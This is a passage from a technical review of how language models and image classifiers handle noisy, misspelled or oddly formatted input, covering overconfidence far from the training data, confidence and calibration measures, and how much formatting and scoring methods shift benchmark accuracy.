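where p is the model's prediction, H(p) is its entropy and q is the token-frequency distribution. Higher entropy reduces D directly unless the last term grows enough to compensate. The study also found individual neurons that move the output towards or away from token frequencies, which is better evidence that models use these frequencies to regulate confidence.

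Uncertain language models usually fall back on repetition, degenerate text or hallucinated facts rather than a stream of common words, as Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues found in *From Loops to Oops* (2024). Models with more parameters, more pretraining or instruction training tended to hallucinate, while weaker ones tended to repeat themselves. Even the best models moved from hallucinations to degenerate text and then to repetition as their uncertainty rose within a single text.

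So an advanced model's fallback still depends on the prompt. For example, a model asked for a biography may make up the facts but still write a biography. *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (2021) gives a possible reason. It finds that interpolating between two simpler predictors, one using only nearby words and one using only wider context, best approximates a model's predictions in surprising contexts. A model may therefore keep using part of an unfamiliar prompt when it can't combine all of it, so the single constant of the image experiments is a poor guide to what a chatbot will write.

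In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on clean stories, then gave it stories with typos. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more internal features became active in one of its later layers. The model's internal signal does not appear to fade on this unfamiliar text, although a count of active features does not measure how strong each one is.

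Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder problems concentrate a model's last hidden state in fewer of its coordinates. In a state with the values 3, 1, 1 and 1, the largest coordinate accounts for 9/12, or 75%, of the total squared size. Halving every value leaves that share at 75%, so this measure cannot detect whether the signal shrinks. The study varied the difficulty of the task, for example by adding wrong answer options, but not its formatting. Neither study tested whether answers to different questions become more alike as formatting gets stranger, as the default account predicts.

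### Confidence that grows with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the opposing theorem. A ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from ReLUs and ordinary layers divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

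As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where every class score changes along a straight line. The class whose score has the largest slope ends up with the highest score, and its lead grows without limit. For example, if two classes have scores of 2α + 1 and 1.5α + 3, the first class has a probability of 18% at α = 1, 95% at α = 10, and 99.97% at α = 20. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% in this way for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the region.

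This behaviour depends on the architecture. Radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training points, provably give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values cannot. The researchers therefore also measured the average confidence of ordinary image classifiers, meaning the probability of the most likely class:

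| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Another kind of image | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 82% (handwritten letters) | 46% |
| House numbers | 98% | 73% (animals and vehicles) | 72% |
| Animals and vehicles | 95% | 80% (house numbers) | 83% |

Confidence fell in every case, which agrees with the drift that Kang and colleagues later described. But each of these classifiers had ten classes, so a prediction close to the default would have had a confidence of around 10 to 20%, and their confidence stayed far above that. A network's predictions can therefore move towards the default and still be seriously overconfident.

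Brightening noise images was enough to raise confidence again. For half of the images, the digit classifier was 99.9% confident once the pixel values were multiplied by 1.5 or less. When Hein and colleagues cut the brightened values back to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. They had searched for the brightness that caused the failure, so these figures do not measure how often it would happen by accident.

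When the researchers added noise images to the training data and trained the classifiers to give every class equal probability on those images, average confidence on noise fell to 10%. As with Llama 2, the classifiers' response to unfamiliar inputs depended partly on how they were trained to handle unfamiliar examples.

### When outputs settle and when they run away

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two findings. They trained small networks to compute x² from values between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. Beyond the training range, a ReLU network's output continues roughly along its last straight line. If that line is 6x − 9, the network gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100.

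Outside the training range, networks with a sigmoid function, which levels off for large inputs, approached constant values of about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The outputs of networks with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in transformers, grew without limit on both sides. At x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000, one GELU network gave about 1,100.

According to Rocha and colleagues, outputs tend to settle near a constant when a network has many input dimensions, normalisation layers and a softmax that keeps its probabilities between 0 and 1. They diverge when a network has few inputs, no normalisation and an output that can be any number. Rocha and colleagues consider both the same failure, because the network does not compute the rule that produced the data in either case.

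This explains why a network that predicts a number can diverge while a classifier's probabilities cannot. It does not fully reconcile Hein and colleagues' results with the 2023 experiments, because both studied classifiers with a softmax, whose probabilities can still approach 1 when the scores behind them diverge. The results differ because rotating a digit shrank the signal inside the network, while multiplying every pixel value by ever larger factors eventually makes it grow.

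Language models have many dimensions, normalisation layers and a softmax, so on this account their predictions should settle. Each token also enters the network as a fixed list of numbers, so nobody can multiply a prompt by 20, and the theorem about ReLU networks doesn't apply directly. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that the models settle on a cautious prediction. The B-and-C version of Llama 2 settled on two letters that were often wrong. Rocha and colleagues point out that settling can be more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to question a plausible answer than an absurd one.

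## Whether confidence falls on unusual input

If odd input made a model less sure of its answers, software could pass its low-confidence answers to a person. The first meaning of "weaker prior", uncertainty about the source, suggests that this should work at least sometimes. But in most of the experiments with typos, confidence poorly predicts which answers the typos made wrong, and the result depends heavily on how researchers measure confidence.

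### Four measures of confidence

Researchers use four main measures:

- Top-token probability is the probability of the model's most likely next token. For a longer answer, researchers often take the geometric mean over its tokens, so two tokens at 90% and 40% give 60%.
- Entropy takes account of the whole distribution, including how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options.
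- Agreement between samples is the share of repeated runs that reach the same answer.
- Stated confidence is the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

Top probability and entropy can rank the same answers differently. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 40%, 0% and 0% on one question, and 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% on another. The second question has the higher top probability, which suggests more confidence, but also the higher entropy (1.36 bits against 0.97), which suggests less.

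A model's reported confidence can mislead people in practice. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited decision models, which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each instead of writing text. One model gave 89.6% to "immediate" for a patient with chest pain, but returned a "confidence" of 0.632. That number was calculated as 1 − H/ln K, where H is the entropy of the probabilities in nats and K is the number of options, so it does not mean that the answer has a 63% chance of being right.

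In longer answers, high token probabilities don't guarantee that repeated runs will agree. If a model writes a 200-token solution with 99% probability at every token, the geometric mean is 99%, but the probability of that exact text is 13%. Most other runs will differ somewhere, and agreement depends on whether they still reach the same final answer.

Different words can also express the same answer. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, describes a prompt that produces "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with probability 0.15. After a harmless rewording, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for "urgent" is 0.60 both times. In tests with two models, Dixon found that probabilities computed from the models' language did better than the numbers the models printed,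 and stayed largely stable under paraphrase.

### When lower confidence is harmless

Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b of the n answers fall into bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. Here are 100 answers in two bins, first with clean questions and then with two possible effects of typos:

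| Case | Answers at 90% confidence | Answers at 60% confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60, of which 54 right | 40, of which 24 right | 78% | 0 |
| Typos, confidence falls too | 20, of which 18 right | 80, of which 48 right | 66% | 0 |
| Typos, confidence stays put | 60, of which 45 right | 40, of which 21 right | 66% | 0.12 |

The typos lower accuracy by 12 points in both cases. In the second row, the model stays calibrated, so its lower confidence is harmless. In the third row, a program that accepts answers at 90% confidence will be wrong a quarter of the time instead of a tenth.

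A model can have low calibration error and still give no useful warning of its mistakes. If it is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence on every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A ranking score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

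### Rewording the instruction

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's confidence varies when only the instruction changes. They used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They applied ten ways of estimating confidence to 11 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters.

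Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across the ten instructions. On two of their four sets of factual questions, scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. Token probability scored 0.94 and 0.95, so it typically varied by 5 or 6 points on a 100-point scale, while stated confidence scored 0.99 and 0.98.

Stated confidence can be steady and still inaccurate, since a model that always stated 90% confidence would get a perfect robustness score. On PopQA, which asks about facts of varying obscurity, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.61 and a ranking score of 0.66. Token probability was less steady but better on both measures, at 0.39 and 0.84.

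Xia and colleagues also compared confidence only across instructions that led to equivalent answers. This isolates the effect of wording on confidence but excludes cases where a new wording changes the answer, which is when a warning signal matters most. They did not test typos or broken formatting.

### Decision models and typing errors

Delaunay tested how typos affect five open decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, typos in 20% of the longer content words lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 10 points and changed 17% of its answers. Its calibration error rose by 0.030, but the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.09, so the data are compatible with no change.

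Average confidence probably also fell. On clean text, confidence averaged 84.8%, accuracy was 86.3% and calibration error was 0.037. If confidence had stayed at 84.8% while accuracy fell to about 76%, calibration error would have been at least 0.085, above the 0.067 these figures imply. This is only weak evidence for the harmless case because the interval is wide.

The same typos changed 5 to 8% of the answers from three of the larger models. Removing capitals and punctuation, or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed calibration error by less than 0.05 in every test. Misleading content made the smallest model more overconfident than messy form did. On a difficult set of typo-free sentence pairs, which share so many words that one sentence seems to follow from the other, this model was 87.6% confident but only 66.3% accurate.

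In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) examined one way developers might use such numbers, in which a program acts on an answer if its top probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise asks a person. The developer chooses the threshold using clean messages so that at least 95% of the accepted answers are right. Brom then tested the thresholds on messages with random typing errors, swapped words, and missing accents and punctuation. The models were Jev, a commercial decision model, and Laya, an open one tested both in its original form and after further training on the task.

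| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Below 95% target, clean | Below 95% target, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Laya, further trained | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Laya, further trained | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, original | English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |
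| Laya, original | Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |

The last two columns give the share of threshold choices for which fewer than 95% of accepted answers were right. Most thresholds failed after a small loss of accuracy, but this does not prove that confidence did not fall. Jev is more than 95% accurate on clean English, so its threshold can accept almost everything. Once overall accuracy drops to 94.8%, such a threshold fails even if every probability is perfectly calibrated. Jev's thresholds failed less often in Portuguese, probably because it was less accurate there to begin with and the thresholds had to be stricter.

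The original Laya is a better test of the confidence signal, because it can reach 95% only by rejecting many of its answers. Its confidence still filtered out enough errors for most thresholds to hold in English, but not in Portuguese.

### Text generators and typing errors

Decision models return probabilities directly, and their developers train them for calibration. Models that write text may behave differently. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) compared two diffusion language models, LLaDA and DREAM, with two ordinary models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models start with blank positions and first fill in the ones they are most confident about.

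The main test used 400 maths word problems, with and without swapped letters. The swaps lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its average confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. Calibration error rose from 0.428 to 0.610, almost entirely because accuracy fell. This is the dangerous case from the example above, and LLaDA was already far too confident on clean text.

| Model | Type | Ranking, clean | Ranking, typos | Wrong answers above 95% confidence, clean | Wrong answers above 95% confidence, typos |
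|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 0.664 | 0.575 | 100% | 99.2% |
| DREAM 7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 | 77.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Left to right | 0.741 | 0.628 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 0.624 | 0.612 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

DREAM is the exception. Typos took most of its wrong answers below 95% confidence, as expected if typos weaken its priors. But its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones at close to chance, both with and without typos. A general drop in confidence like this can show that the input is unusual, but it is little help in choosing which answers to check.

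The two ordinary models rarely gave wrong answers more than 95% confidence, with or without typos. They were still overconfident. On misspelled problems, Llama 3 had a calibration error of 0.576 and an accuracy of 31.5%. Typos also reduced Llama 3's ranking score more than LLaDA's, although Llama 3's was higher both with and without them. Qwen's score hardly changed. Yadav and colleagues limit their conclusions to these four systems rather than diffusion models in general, partly because diffusion models and ordinary models compute confidence differently.

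LLaDA's internal states did contain information about the typos, since a simple classifier trained on them could distinguish clean from misspelled questions almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on the scale used for ranking. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the model turns a misspelled question into a coherent one and then solves that question consistently, even if it is not the one the user meant. Its confidence would then reflect how well the answer fits the repaired question. This is plausible because models readily rebuild damaged words, but the ranking results do not test it directly.

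Accuracy can also miss changes in probability. If the right answer drops from 90% to 60%, it is still the model's top choice, so accuracy stays the same, but its surprise rises from 0.15 to 0.74 bits. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French text and found that larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but their average surprise at the right answer did not necessarily rise less. For Gemma-3-27B-it, heavier keyboard typos reduced accuracy less than light ones but raised surprise more. Surprise can rise because right answers lose probability or because wrong answers gain it, so it doesn't show whether the models became more hesitant.

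### POSIX and the likelihood of the same response

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index of how much the likelihood of a response moves when the prompt changes form. Take N equivalent prompts x₁ to x_N, and let y_j be the model's response to x_j, with L_j tokens. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) × |log(P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j))|

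and POSIX is the average of ψ over many sets. Suppose a clean and a messy prompt both lead to the one-token answer "100", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Each prompt contributes |ln(0.6/0.9)| = 0.41, so ψ is 0.41 although the answer never changed. A test of accuracy would record no effect.

ψ would be the same if the messy prompt gave the higher probability, because the formula discards the sign. POSIX therefore measures how much likelihood changes, but not whether confidence falls. It also rises when the prompts lead to different responses, so a high value can mean a changed answer, a changed probability for the same answer, or both.

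Chatterjee and colleagues used it to compare four base models with their post-trained versions, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they made 20 variants with spelling errors and 20 with different templates, which changed details such as separators and labels. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and the open-ended requests from Alpaca. The first number in each cell is for the base model and the second is for the post-trained one.

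| Model | Multiple choice, spelling | Multiple choice, template | Open-ended, spelling | Open-ended, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.083 / 0.082 | 1.12 / 0.81 | 0.15 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3 | 0.086 / 0.087 | 1.11 / 1.05 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Mistral | 0.065 / 0.105 | 1.22 / 1.46 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.12 |
| OLMo | 0.197 / 0.527 | 1.67 / 1.50 | 0.36 / 0.65 | 0.37 / 0.19 |

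With natural logarithms, a value of 0.083 means that each token's probability typically changed by a factor of about 1.09, while 1.12 means a factor of about 3. Changing the template of a multiple-choice question therefore changed likelihoods far more than misspelling it did. This may be partly because a template can affect whether the model writes "B", "(B)" or the full answer.

Post-training did not make likelihoods steadier overall. Misspellings in open-ended requests changed likelihoods more in all four post-trained models than in their base models, but new templates for multiple-choice questions changed them less in three of the four. The larger changes may occur because post-training often makes distributions more concentrated, so the same internal disturbance can change log-probability more.

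These results don't show whether odd input brings back base-model behaviour, the third meaning of "weaker prior", because POSIX compares each model's responses only with its own responses to other prompts. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the values are weak evidence about current models.

### Confidence as a warning signal

A warning signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones on the messy input itself. Yadav and colleagues compared several candidates on LLaDA's answers to misspelled maths problems:

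| Signal | Times the model runs | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 1 | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Token confidence, rescaled | 1 | 0.575 | 0.133 |
| Typo detector | 1 | 0.533 | 0.012 |
| Classifier on internal states | 1 | 0.665 | 0.123 |
| Agreement with one extra answer | 2 | 0.711 | 0.394 |
| Agreement with ten extra answers | 11 | 0.842 | 0.117 |

Token confidence barely separated LLaDA's right answers from its wrong ones. In the more confident half of its answers, 57.5% were wrong, compared with 62.8% of all answers. Rescaling lowers every confidence value without changing the order, so the more confident half would contain the same answers. The typo detector had the lowest calibration error in the table but ranked answers worst, because its score depends on the question and not on the answer. Token entropy did little better than raw confidence, with a ranking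 score below 0.59.

Agreement with ten extra answers was by far the best measure of confidence, with a calibration error of 0.117. Accuracy was 37.2%, and average agreement can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so average agreement was at most about 49%. LLaDA's average confidence in each token was 98% on the same kind of input, yet repeated runs often gave different answers. Yadav and colleagues give no matching agreement figure for clean questions, so it is unclear how much of this disagreement the typos caused.

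The classifier on internal states needs only one run, but it requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals. It improved ranking on five of eleven benchmarks but not on the other six, and it made ranking clearly worse on one of those six.

The available signals depend on who is using the model. Someone typing into a chat window can ask the same question several times in fresh conversations and compare the answers, which is the easiest version of the agreement test. They can also ask how sure the model is, but stated confidence hardly changed with rewording in Xia and colleagues' tests, which did not include typos. A developer may be able to read token probabilities, but often can't compute full entropy for commercial models. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) lists some of its metrics as unavailable for closed models.

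Agreement can also miss errors, because a model that misreads a typo the same way every time, or that has fallen back on a fixed default, will give consistent but wrong answers. The strong result for agreement comes from one diffusion model on one set of maths problems, with swapped letters and no stray markup, so it may not carry over to broken HTML or to a large commercial assistant. Whatever signal developers choose, Brom's results suggest that they should set its threshold using messages as messy as the ones their users send.

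## How much formatting changes accuracy

Published estimates of how much formatting changes accuracy range from less than 1 percentage point to more than 80. The highest come from studies that compare the best and worst of many formats, mostly with models from 2023. An average change of format has a much smaller effect, and some of the reported loss occurs because scoring software marks correct answers as wrong.

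### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar and colleagues found the largest changes in accuracy from formatting. They wrote a small grammar to generate equivalent formats. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A format joins several fields with spaces, line breaks or other dividers. The grammar also has rules that exclude unnatural combinations, such as a line break after every label when the fields share a line.

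The format spread of a task is

max_i a(p_i) − min_i a(p_i)

where a(p_i) is the accuracy with format p_i. Testing hundreds of formats on every question is expensive, so the researchers used Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among many options. For each format, the method counts the right answers s and the wrong answers f, then draws a plausible accuracy from the distribution Beta(α + s, β + f), where α and β encode a starting guess. It tests the format with the highest draw on another 20 questions, updates the counts and repeats. Half the trials go to finding the best format, and the other half go to finding the worst by following the lowest draw. With 320 formats and 51,200 trials, the estimated spread was within 1 point of the true one. Giving every format an equal share of the trials left an error of up to 4 points.

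The tests covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama-2-13B. With 320 formats, Llama-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

A single small change was sometimes enough, as in these examples, where {} marks the slot for the text:

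| Worse format | Better format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| `passage:{}`, new line, `answer:{}` | The same without colons | 4.3% → 82.6% |
| `Passage::{} Answer::{}` | The same with a space after the colons | 7.6% → 63.8% |
| `COMMENT: {} ANSWER: {}` | The same in lower case | 61.4% → 71.4% |

The first task asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains, so random guessing would score 25%. The model scored 4.3%, which means it consistently chose wrong labels, perhaps by giving one rare label almost every time. It is very unlikely that a colon made the model lose its ability to recognise stereotypes.

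The researchers selected these examples for their large effects. Only 11% of random single formatting changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more when the researchers counted the most probable allowed answer as the model's response. The share was 24% when they required the output to begin with the right answer.

### Why the worst case exceeds the usual loss

A spread in accuracy means little unless the researchers report how many formats they tried, because trying more formats tends to widen it. Suppose a model's accuracy across formats follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two formats picked at random then differ by about 3 points on average. The best and worst of ten differ by about 9 points, and the best and worst of 320 by about 17.

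Someone who has to guarantee a minimum level of performance still needs to know the worst-case score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, 45.48 points below its best. According to Romanou and colleagues, Cao's group argues that the worst score is more informative than the average because it gives a lower bound on a model's capability.

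### Fifteen changes to the same questions

Romanou and colleagues applied a fixed list of 15 changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks instead of searching for the worst format. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points for eight of the changes. Negative numbers are gains. The last row is the plain average of all 15 losses.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
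|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, each word with probability 0.5 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Common small words removed | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Random runs of 1 to 10 spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Five quotation marks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| Five line breaks at each end | −1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| A persona added to the prompt | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 14.8 |
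| New sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | −1.8 |
| Average of all 15 changes | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

The other seven changes were merged words, split words, spaces at each end, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase, synonyms and a free rewording.

The study's headline loss of about 21% came from quotation marks in Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the eight models. The losses of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 are also worst cases, each taken from the change that lowered that model's accuracy most. Even the averages probably overstate the loss for an ordinary user, since few people misspell half their words.

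The GPT-5 figures need particular caution because the researchers ran the model with minimal reasoning. Its clean score of 74.0% was below the 75.7% of Qwen3-4B, a very small open model, so the test setup evidently lowered GPT-5's accuracy even on clean inputs. The results for both commercial models also depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the largest loss from word-level changes was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be chance. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

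More changes to a prompt usually lowered accuracy further. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose, but changed irregularly as the number of added quotation marks, spaces or line breaks rose. Some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by up to about 45%, and the size of the drop could depend on which change came first.

Accuracy fell most when models had to write code. On the HumanEval programming exercises, word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied these changes into their programs, so their scores could fall without any loss of programming knowledge. After reading split words, for example, a model could write `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the intended logic but cannot run.

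### Reordered rankings

A few points of accuracy matter when comparing models with similar scores. Across the six open models in Romanou and colleagues' study, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. That figure includes every reordering, even a swap between two models with almost equal scores, so it doesn't show how large the reorderings were.

Spearman's rank correlation is more informative. If d is the number of places a model moves and K is the number of models, the correlation is

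ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six models gives a rank correlation of 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 with spaces around punctuation. With typos it was 0.82, equivalent to about three such swaps, and with quotation marks it was 0.67, roughly equivalent to moving one model three places. These figures are for prompts without worked examples. Most of the rankings were more stable when the prompts included examples.

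Sclar and colleagues had reported similar reversals in 2023. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. They therefore recommend that researchers comparing models report a range of scores across several formats, but accept that a developer building a product can choose one format that works well and keep it.

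### When the scoring causes the loss

A model can choose the right answer but be marked wrong because it writes the answer in an unexpected form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of models' reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each question. On multiple-choice questions, the conventional scoring compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options. In the alternative, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the model's written answer and judged whether it matched the correct one.

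With conventional scoring on ARC-Challenge, a school science exam, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

Conventional scoring can go wrong with a template that has the model reply "I have chosen option [choice]". The reply naturally starts with "I", so the probability of a bare "A" or "B" in that position may reveal little about which option the model would pick.

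Sclar and colleagues also compared the probabilities of allowed answers in their main results, so part of the spread they found may have the same cause. Hua and colleagues found that using the judge reduced the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model of the same generation, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the steadier results aren't due only to newer models.

A judging model can make mistakes, so three students labelled 600 answers from each benchmark. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with the students' majority label overall, though less closely on questions about stories. A judge is not always necessary, since conventional software that recognised equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as the judge's on a maths benchmark.

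These templates used different instructions and option labels, but all were in clean English, without typos, stray tags or broken spacing. The results are strong evidence that ordinary rewording matters less than people had thought, but they don't show that damaged text is harmless.

The scoring method probably also exaggerated some of the accuracy losses from damaged text. Romanou and colleagues told models to put their choice inside an answer tag, and scored only what was in the tag. Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included some worked examples and had quotation marks at each end. Random guessing among four or five options would score 20 to 25%, so many of the model's answers probably had no readable tag.

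Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have lost some marks in the same way. Typos, missing small words and random spaces lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points on average in the main results. When a separate analysis excluded questions where the software could not extract an answer, the same three changes lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. The two losses are not strictly comparable, because the second analysis pooled all the questions while the first gave each benchmark equal weight. Scoring does not explain the whole loss, though, since accuracy still fell when every answer was readable.

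*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) covers a related case, in which only the requested output format changes. It compares 140,000 outputs from four assistants on seven tasks. Much of the difference in accuracy between formats depended on whether software could extract an answer at all, and some models were much more sensitive to format than others.

The problem persists in newer models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the most extreme case, the same outputs from a small specialised model scored 0.3% when the whole output had to equal the answer and 80.0% when it only had to begin with the answer. Among the eight models that showed such a gap, the median was 1.3 points.

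The audit mostly varied the testing software rather than the questions, but one case showed a real effect of formatting. A benchmark's instructions contained an unfilled placeholder where the answer should go. Two models returned mostly empty output, Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, and a fourth continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder.

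A badly formatted answer is a minor problem for a person, who can still understand "It's the second one." A program written to extract a letter from inside a tag can't use that answer, so the failure is real for the developer even if the model picked the right option.

### Stable averages can hide changing answers

Changing a prompt's format can change a model's answers to individual questions without changing its average accuracy. Suppose a new template makes a model miss five questions it used to get right, but correctly answer five others it used to miss. Its score is unchanged, but users asking any of those ten questions would see a different result.

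In tests by Hua and colleagues, changing the template changed which questions were answered correctly, even when overall accuracy barely moved. Students labelled answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy varied by only half a point, 14% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and wrongly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates.

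Agreement across all 12 templates is a strict test, because a single different result fails it. If each template changed the usual result on a random 2.6% of questions, about 73% of questions (0.974¹²) would get the same result with all 12. A user who switches from one clean wording to another may therefore seldom see a difference.

Romanou and colleagues separate changing answers from hard questions with a variance formula. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of it. Then

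Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term measures differences between questions, and the second measures changes between versions of the same question. If the model answers a share q_i of the versions of question i correctly, the first term is the variance of the q_i, and the second is the average of q_i(1 − q_i). The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total. Here are three imaginary models that all average 80% on ten questions:

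| Pattern of answers | Between questions | Between versions | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 always right, 2 always wrong | 0.16 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 always right, 4 right in half the versions | 0.06 | 0.10 | 63% |
| All 10 right in 80% of versions | 0 | 0.16 | 100% |

In the real tests, brittleness was around 50% for most of the open models and above about 25% for the commercial ones. A model that averages 65% on a benchmark has a total variance of 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. If half of that comes from differences between versions of the same question, two random versions have a 23% chance (2 × 0.114) of getting different results. Average accuracy fell by only a few points, so many of these changes must turn wrong answers into right ones.

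The brittleness score depends on which changes the researchers chose, and these included some severe ones. It is also an upper limit, because each version was run only once, so any random variation in a model's answers counts as brittleness, as do answers that the software could not read. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that formatting halves a model's accuracy.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

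In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect from rewording than the other studies do. They tested 23 models on MMLU questions after a Llama model had replaced words with synonyms or changed the sentence structure. Synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and new sentence structures lowered it by 1.6. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 and 1.8 points respectively. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend heavily on particular words.

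Some of the synonyms also changed the meaning. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The reworded version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and another technical term, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model had instructions to keep technical terms but evidently didn't always follow them. A student who had learned the theory by name might also hesitate over the new options. The rearranged version kept every term intact, which may be one reason it did less harm.

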